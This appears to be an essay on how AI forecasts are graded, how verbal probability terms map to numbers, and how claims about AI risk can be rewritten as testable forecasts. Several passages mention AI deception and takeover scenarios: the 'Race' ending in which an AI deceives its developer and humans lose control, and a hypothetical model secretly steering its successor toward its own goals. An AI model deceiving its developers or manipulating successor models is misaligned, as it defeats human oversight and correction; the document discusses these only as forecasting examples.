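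A forecaster's record on other questions is limited evidence of whether to trust her long-run forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The more accurate participants' views of the long-term risks did not differ consistently from those of the less accurate ones, so short-run accuracy couldn't show whose long-run views to trust.

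### Recent gradings of AI forecasts

The same tournament includes a rare test of low probabilities. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their logarithmic scores on that outcome are −3.77 and −2.45, respectively. Neither group had ruled it out, and one surprise can't show that 2.3% was wrong. But the superforecasters' probabilities were too low on all four AI benchmarks with results. On average, they gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, while experts gave them 24.6%.

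Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule will score well through years of little change, but it will miss an important change when one happens.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the first year of the group's scenario with events. It found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% is an average by category, which the group used because seven of the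 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. By August 2026 AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some older predictions.

The group graded its own forecasts, though it published the details. Even a perfect grade would be little evidence about the paths the forecasts excluded, because these figures measure how fast the world moved along one path. Progress at exactly the predicted pace would be equally consistent with the companies being able or unable to stop. In August the group also made its forecasts of future milestones conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but it also means a deliberate slowdown would void them rather than prove them wrong.

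Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
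| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the survey's forecasters made the opposite of the usual mistake by failing to rule out something impossible. The highest possible average score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, is estimated at 1.82, but a few people forecast a higher score. Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limit, although the survey included the figures needed to calculate it.

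The annual State of AI Report (2026) has the longest record. It grades its own predictions, and of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The report deliberately predicts unusual events, because predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". A long list of exclusions would have the same problem.

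Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Anyone who had called it impossible in 2018 would have looked right for a year or more.

None of these gradings covers close to the roughly 300 events needed to distinguish a forecaster who says 0% from one who correctly says 5%. They show that people can predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead and that superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but they can't show which untried policies would have worked.

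### Words for low probabilities

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories, but hadn't given enough numbers for anyone to judge how wrong he was.

Some institutions try to prevent this by giving words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses overlapping ranges, in which "unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10%, "extremely unlikely" 0–5% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. American intelligence analysts follow a directive with separate bands, in which "almost no chance" or "remote" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "unlikely" 20–45%. The table gives the term with the narrowest range that fits each probability.

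| Chance | IPCC | American intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Exceptionally unlikely | No term |
| 3% | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance, or remote |
| 8% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |

Neither scale has a word for "impossible". The IPCC's lowest range runs from 0% to 1%, and the American scale starts at 1%. Saying that a policy with a 5% chance of great benefit has "almost no chance" is nearly as risky as calling it "infeasible".

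Even well-defined words convey a probability less precisely than a number does. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that verbal phrases, and scales with too few categories, made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. A co-author of hers added that precision helped especially with very rare events. So a forecaster should always give the number, and can add a word for people who skim. Forecasters should use "impossible" only when they name the hard constraint, and "infeasible" only when they give the probability that the agents would succeed if they tried.

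### Three published exclusions, rewritten

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by one author that doesn't speak for the institute, calls the scenario's "Race" ending "the only realistic path presented". In that ending the leading company keeps going despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and humans lose control. The last word of the quotation matters, because the author is comparing two stories. The "Slowdown" ending is one detailed story, and as Kokotajlo says, a full story is far less likely to come true than a single claim. The review itself calls it plausible, though unlikely, that the world will reach 2050 without handing itself over to AI. So it rules out one version of a slowdown, mainly because the author doubts that people can coordinate so well or that leaders would take the danger so seriously. A claim that could test those doubts is:

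> If a leading American developer confirms between January 2027 and December 2030 that its strongest model secretly tried to make its successor serve the model's own goals, there is a 10% chance that the developer will withdraw that model within 30 days and keep it out of use for six months. This assumes no new law requires the withdrawal. The estimate is based on commercial and national rivalry, which is a soft constraint.

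The review gives no probability, so the 10% only illustrates what someone who shares its view might say. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a reason to choose a higher probability, though they lasted days or weeks.

The same review says "Only a global moratorium seems likely to work". It doesn't define "work", but it does give a reason: if the United States and China both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take models to other countries and start again there. That prediction can be graded:

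> If the United States and China both halt frontier training by the end of 2030 and maintain the halt for two years, there is a 70% chance that, within those two years, a developer in a third country will train a model stronger than any that existed when the halt began. This assumes that no other country joins the halt. The reason is that people and copied models can cross borders.

The Berkeley professors who proposed the hardwired pause would presumably choose a much lower figure, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The 70% is again an illustration, but the two sides would now disagree about the same event.

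The third exclusion is technical. In its August update AI Futures Project calls it unrealistic that there will always be some important coding tasks that people do better than AI, and says that "eventually" AI will be able to do them all. Without a date, no observation could ever count against this. With one, it might become:

> There is a 25% chance that, on 1 January 2035, expert programmers working without AI will still outperform the best AI, at equal cost, on at least 10 of 200 coding tasks chosen at random from a leading developer's work. The claim is void if governments or companies have halted frontier training for more than six months in total. The figure is low because the amount by which AI speeds up programmers is growing rapidly.

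The closest published estimate is from one of the project's forecasters, who gives an 80% chance that by January 2035 there will be an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The figure here is a little higher than the remaining 20% because a company might prefer the AI overall even if people still did a few tasks better. The clause about halts replaces "as fast as is technically feasible" because someone could argue that OpenAI's own pauses had already broken that condition.

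### A template

The same pattern works for most claims of this kind:

> As of [date], there is a [number]% chance that [agent] will [action], bringing about [outcome] by [deadline]. This estimate takes [facts] as given. The chance of a serious attempt, defined as [test], is [number]%, and the chance that such an attempt succeeds is [number]%. The main reason is [theorem, physical limit, record of failure or conflict of interest], a [hard or soft] constraint. [Event] would change the estimate. [Person or organisation] will grade the claim on [date] using [evidence]. The claim is void if [condition].

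The first number should equal the second times the third, unless the outcome could also happen without an attempt. If the forecaster believes the path is impossible, she has to base that belief on a hard constraint, and she should say how sure she is that the constraint applies.

For a path that nobody took, the historian replaces a forecast's deadline with the last date on which she thinks the path was open, and states which past event or condition she is changing. Nobody will ever score her probability against an outcome, so instead of a scoring date she should name the records that would change it, such as board minutes or rivals' launch plans, and say whether each would raise or lower it.
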